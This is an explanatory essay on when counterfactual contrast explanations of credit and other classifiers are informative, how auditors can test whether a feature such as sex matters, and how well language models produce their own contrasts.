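The definition compares patterns rather than classifiers because almost every explanation excludes some classifier. Suppose a decision tree computes a score, and the explanation reports how fast the score changes as the applicant's income changes. A tree's score is flat except at its cut-offs, so the reported rate is almost always zero. A rate of zero excludes every tree with a cut-off at exactly her income. But for each of those trees, another tree with the cut-off a fraction of a penny away classifies everyone in the sample the same way. The explanation is therefore uninformative, because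 it excludes no pattern.

(The first version of the paper, from August 2025, instead measured how well the remaining classifiers could fit random labels. The positive results hold under both definitions.)

### Any contrast, or the nearest one?

The first bank's features are all yes/no. When features vary continuously, the applicant can learn much less from a weak contrast, which is any input with a different label. Günther and colleagues prove that weak contrasts are uninformative if the class contains decision trees of every depth, all continuous score functions, or all differentiable ones.

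The proof for trees starts with any random sample and any pattern of predictions for it. A deep enough tree can have a tiny box around each person in the sample, with whatever prediction the pattern requires. It can also have separate boxes for the applicant and her contrast, with the labels given in the explanation. Every pattern is therefore consistent with the explanation. The only new label she has learned is the contrast's, and a random sample from a continuous distribution almost never contains that exact input. Continuous and differentiable functions are just as flexible, because they can pass through any finite set of points.

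Weak contrasts become informative if the applicant knows that the tree has limited depth. Suppose a bank records only income, scaled from 0 to 1, and its tree tests income at most twice before reaching a decision. The tree then divides incomes into at most four regions. The bank refuses an applicant at 0.4 and tells her that it would approve 0.5. Her refusal alone is consistent with a tree that approves 0.15, refuses 0.25 and approves 0.35, since this pattern and her refusal need exactly four regions. The approval at 0.5 would need a fifth, so she can rule that pattern out. The general proof works the same way, with 2ᴷ regions for a tree of depth *K*.

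A limit on how fast the score can change also helps. A function is *L*-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most *L* times the distance between two inputs. Suppose the bank approves scores above 0, *L* is 2, and the contrast has a score of 0.1. Every input within 0.05 of the contrast then has a positive score too, so the bank approves a whole neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues require the explainer to report the contrast's score in this case. Without it, the score might be barely above 0, and the neighbourhood could be as small as you like. (Strictly, their definition compares scores as well as labels, and a contrast without its score already rules out a clearly negative score right beside it. The applicant needs the score to conclude anything about labels.)

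A guaranteed nearest contrast is informative even for the richest of these classes, because it implies that the bank's model refuses everyone in a ball around the applicant. A random sample has some chance of falling entirely inside that ball. Her refusal alone would be consistent with the bank approving everyone in such a sample, but the contrast rules this out.

The guarantee has to cover a region with some volume. Some explainers look only for the nearest contrast that changes a single feature. Günther and colleagues show that such contrasts are uninformative for the rich classes too, because they determine the labels only along a few lines through the applicant, and a random sample almost never lands on one of those lines.

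A contrast still restricts the model if it is guaranteed to be nearest to within a known error, so Günther and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that it restricts nothing once the guarantee of nearness is gone. For example, the approximate contrasts of Alavi Razavi Ravari and colleagues have a permitted error of *d*² when the boundary is at distance *d*. If the contrast is 0.24 away, the boundary must be at least 0.2 away, because 0.2 + 0.2² = 0.24. The applicant still knows every label within 0.2. She can't use a contrast from software that has no guarantee about distance.

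### Why more weak contrasts do not help

If a bank uses a linear rule, twenty customers could reconstruct it by pooling their explanations. If nothing limits the form of the rule, no finite number of customers with weak contrasts can learn anything in Günther and colleagues' sense. The proof barely changes. A thousand explanations provide two thousand labelled inputs, and a deep enough tree can fit all of them along with any pattern of labels on a new sample.

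Labels are no more informative than explanations here. A weak contrast is a labelled example, and if the rule could be anything, no finite number of labelled examples lets us infer the label of any other input with certainty. The customers with the linear rule succeeded because they knew its form. Without an assumption about the model, more data of the same kind would not be enough.

The bank could supply that ingredient, since it can inspect its own model. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues propose that the bank attach a description of where its advice holds. A contrast is stable if the bank approves everyone in some box around it that has positive width in every feature. Advice is stable around the applicant if everyone in some box around her is refused now and would be approved after making the same change. Either property makes the explanation informative. Knowing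 that even higher savings would not hurt the applicant is not enough, because that again determines labels only along a line.

One of their cards is for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The bank has refused an applicant without savings and advises her to save 100 marks. The card adds that this will work as long as her savings exceed 100 marks and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other credits make no difference, but a change of job might. The card also states that applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same refusal and advice. All this makes the card far more useful than the contrast alone, both to the applicant and to a competitor, who gets two labelled regions of the tree from one query.

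### How big is the region?

An explanation counts as informative if it settles any region with positive probability, however small. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers. With many features, the regions can be very small.

Suppose the possible inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, the applicant is at the centre, and her nearest contrast is 0.5 away. She knows the label of every input within 0.5 of her. With *d* features, the volume of a ball is proportional to the *d*th power of its radius, so these inputs make up 0.5ᵈ of the total.

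| Features | Share of inputs within 0.5 | Radius that would cover half the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.000095% | 0.97 |

With 20 features, the share is 1 in 1,048,576, so settling every label would take at least 1,048,576 contrasts of this kind. That minimum assumes the balls could cover every input without overlapping, which they cannot.

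The ball may contain a larger share of real applicants, because they are not spread evenly. If their 20 features mostly rise and fall together, the data may vary in only three or four independent directions, and a ball of radius 0.5 could include many people who resemble the applicant. But the bank would also have to prove that the ball contains no input with a different label, which can be very hard for a large network.

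### What the strict standard leaves out

Günther and colleagues allow only conclusions that hold for every classifier in the class. People usually act on less certain conclusions. The applicant who learned that a balance of $14,000 would get her the loan may think it 95% likely that the bank uses a sensible cut-off, in which case $15,000 would also be enough. This conclusion is useful to her, but the definition excludes it because the bank might refuse $15,000 in the remaining 5% of cases. Günther and colleagues leave such high-probability arguments to future work, along with the question of how much information an explanation carries.

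*The Query Channel* (2026) offers one way to measure information in bits, by treating the model as a noisy channel, though it does so for explanations made by hiding some features and observing how the output changes, rather than for contrasts. If 3 of 20 features matter, there are 1,140 possible sets of three, so finding the right one takes log₂ 1,140, about 10.2 bits. If each query returned a single yes or no, at least 11 queries would be needed. Unlike informativeness, which is all or nothing, a measure like this can distinguish an explanation that nearly settles a question from one that barely helps to answer it.

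Günther and colleagues also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful heuristics in debugging. A strange contrast can give a developer an idea about what is wrong, which the developer can test with further queries. It matters little if some of these ideas are false, but an applicant who spends two years acting on a false idea is worse off.

Some questions, such as whether the bank's model uses age, don't concern a random sample. A contrast that differs from an applicant only in age proves that the model uses age, even if it isn't the nearest contrast. The contrast may still be uninformative by Günther and colleagues' definition, because on a random sample a model that uses age can produce any pattern that a model without age could.

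### Checking whether one feature matters

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who submits inputs to a company, receives labels and explanations, and wants to know whether the model is sensitive to one feature, such as sex. Two inputs that differ only in that feature form a pair, and the pair is responsive if their labels differ. The auditor must answer "no" if no pair is responsive, and must answer "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if more than a share ε of all pairs are responsive. Between these two cases, either answer is acceptable.

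| What the auditor uses | Model | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of random pairs | Any | Order of (1/ε) log(1/δ) pairs |
| Labels of chosen inputs | Linear, *d* features | Order of *d* log(1/ε) |
| Nearest contrast in l2 distance | Linear | 1 |
| Path through the tree | Tree with *V* nodes | Order of *V* |

The single query works because the step from an input to its nearest contrast is parallel to the weights. If the step leaves a feature unchanged, that feature's weight is zero, so the model ignores it. Learning the weights from labels takes many more queries, even when the boundary passes through the centre of the input space, which is the assumption behind the figure in the table.

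Yadav and colleagues call this partial learning because the auditor doesn't need the scale of the weights or the cut-off. But the contrast lies on the boundary, so the reply also reveals the cut-off, and an auditor who asks only about sex obtains a complete copy of the model.

The method also depends on the l2 distance. For the bank that approves applicants when 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ 3, an l1 contrast changes only income, so an auditor who applied the same check would wrongly conclude that debt is irrelevant. Under the l-infinity distance, the auditor can wrongly conclude that an irrelevant feature matters, because the explainer may change that feature without increasing the distance.

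Trees take up to *V* queries in the worst case because the auditor may have to see every path. In experiments, the average was far lower. For a tree with 1,158 nodes trained on US census data, the auditor found a path that tested sex after 10 queries on average, while testing random pairs took 160. For a credit-default tree with 1,030 nodes, the averages were 54 and 905. (A path that tests sex does not quite prove that sex matters, as both branches may lead to the same decisions.)

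### One feature in a model of unknown form

An auditor who doesn't know the model's form can still test random pairs. If at least 1% of pairs are responsive, a random sample of 299 will include one with probability at least 95%. This sample size doesn't depend on the model's complexity or number of features, so the auditor can use the test even on a network too complex to identify.

A responsive pair proves that the feature matters, whereas 299 unresponsive pairs show only that responsive ones are probably rare. For example, the bank with the profile hidden behind two exceptions recorded ten facts about each applicant. Having a guarantor changes the decision in 511 of 512 pairs, so the first pair almost certainly reveals that it matters. Each of the eight facts in the profile changes the decision in only one pair of 512, and an auditor who tests one of them with 299 random pairs misses that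 pair 56% of the time. Yadav and colleagues' definition permits this mistake at a tolerance of 1%.

Nearest contrasts can help show that a feature never affects the label. With 20 yes/no features, there are 524,288 pairs of inputs that differ only in a given feature. If the nearest contrast to some input is five steps away, all inputs within four steps share a label. That one reply therefore checks 1,160 pairs for each of the 20 features. This is much more efficient than requesting two labels per pair, but it leaves more than 99% of the pairs unchecked.

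A confined search works better with numeric features. An auditor can ask for the nearest contrast that changes nothing but the applicant's age. If there is none, no age would have changed this decision. Such a reply settles the labels only of inputs that differ from the applicant's in age alone. For a rich class it is therefore uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense, but it completely answers the auditor's question about this person.

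Changing one feature and nothing else may be the wrong comparison, because other features can depend on it. For example, a person ten years younger would probably also have had a shorter career. *CAFÉ* (2025) accounts for this in a test of machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model stop relying on something it has learned. For each test case, it builds a pair of inputs that differ in the target feature and in whatever the auditor declares to depend on that feature. Checking for remaining influence takes one pair per case, so the number of queries is proportional to the number of cases and does not grow with the size of the model.

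### When the auditor and the company do not trust each other

All of this assumes honest replies. If the company answers from a different model altogether, Yadav and colleagues see no way to detect this with queries, and they suggest that a trusted third party hold the model. If the labels are honest and only the contrasts may be false, the auditor can check a contrast's label with one query. To test whether the contrast is the nearest input with a different label, Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling closer inputs, moving to any that also has a different label, and repeating the search in the smaller ball. This search can take a long time to find a small region of differently labelled inputs.

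Customers could also pool their explanations and look for contradictions, such as a refusal inside a region where the company had promised approval. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), by Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg, proves that such checks can take an enormous number of queries, especially with many features. The bounds depend heavily on how local the explanations are. The ball in 20 dimensions suggests why. If each explanation covers a millionth of the inputs, one customer's case will hardly ever fall inside the region covered by another customer's explanation.

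The company, by contrast, worries that an audit will reveal its model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes that the company prepare a pool of inputs that reveal much about the property being audited but little else about the model, and that the auditor choose queries from this pool. This protects the model, but a company with something to hide could leave out the most informative inputs. Yadav and colleagues instead suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without disclosing the data behind it.

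### Contrasts for language models

Günther and colleagues restrict their theorems to tables of features and leave text for later. Large language models are an obvious case where the user learns almost nothing from the model's form. They can also write their own contrasts if someone asks how an input would have to differ for the model to give the other answer.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested how good these contrasts are. They used small tables, such as one listing 1,600 possible houses by floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and asked each model whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million. Because they could ask about every house, they knew exactly which contrasts were nearest. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

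When Mayne and colleagues asked only for a contrast, the models nearly always gave an input that changed their answer. But averaged over all models and datasets, it was a nearest contrast only 2.9% of the time. In 46% of the cases where OpenAI's o3 had to explain what would make a cheaper house exceed the price, it gave the largest house in the table, which has five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. This is a valid weak contrast, but the user learns nothing from it that she would not have guessed.

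Asking for the smallest possible change raised the share of nearest contrasts to 14.9%, but many of the proposed changes were too small to alter the answer. On the income data, the share that did alter it fell from 97% to 36%. A user who believed such a reply would have the wrong label for the changed input, which is worse than having a weak contrast. She can check the label by submitting the changed input in a new conversation, which uses one label query.

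Newer results on text suggest that model size helps. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from two families to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to change their own classification. The share of edits that changed it rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The edits mostly stayed close to the original text, but Kalyvas and colleagues do not claim that they were the closest possible, and nobody can list every alternative to a free text to check. Prompting the models to identify the important words first made the edits smaller and closer to what human readers had marked as important, but fewer of them changed the classification.

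Auditors of language models can also test one claim at a time, as Yadav and colleagues did for single features. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) estimates how differently a model treats groups of people in tasks such as detecting hate speech. Its method used no explanations, but it chose its queries carefully and needed about a tenth as many as random sampling.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the search for causes of odd behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was asked to describe a short program whose function took two numbers named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. After an investigating agent renamed the numbers "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. Each investigation runs 5 to 15 experiments like this and costs one to two dollars. This one left nearly everything about the model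 unknown, but it gave strong evidence that the names caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues judge explanations by whether they help someone predict how a given change to the prompt will affect the model's behaviour, which is a looser standard than informativeness. They gave a second AI agent the original conversation and asked it to make such predictions, with or without tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the three tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.
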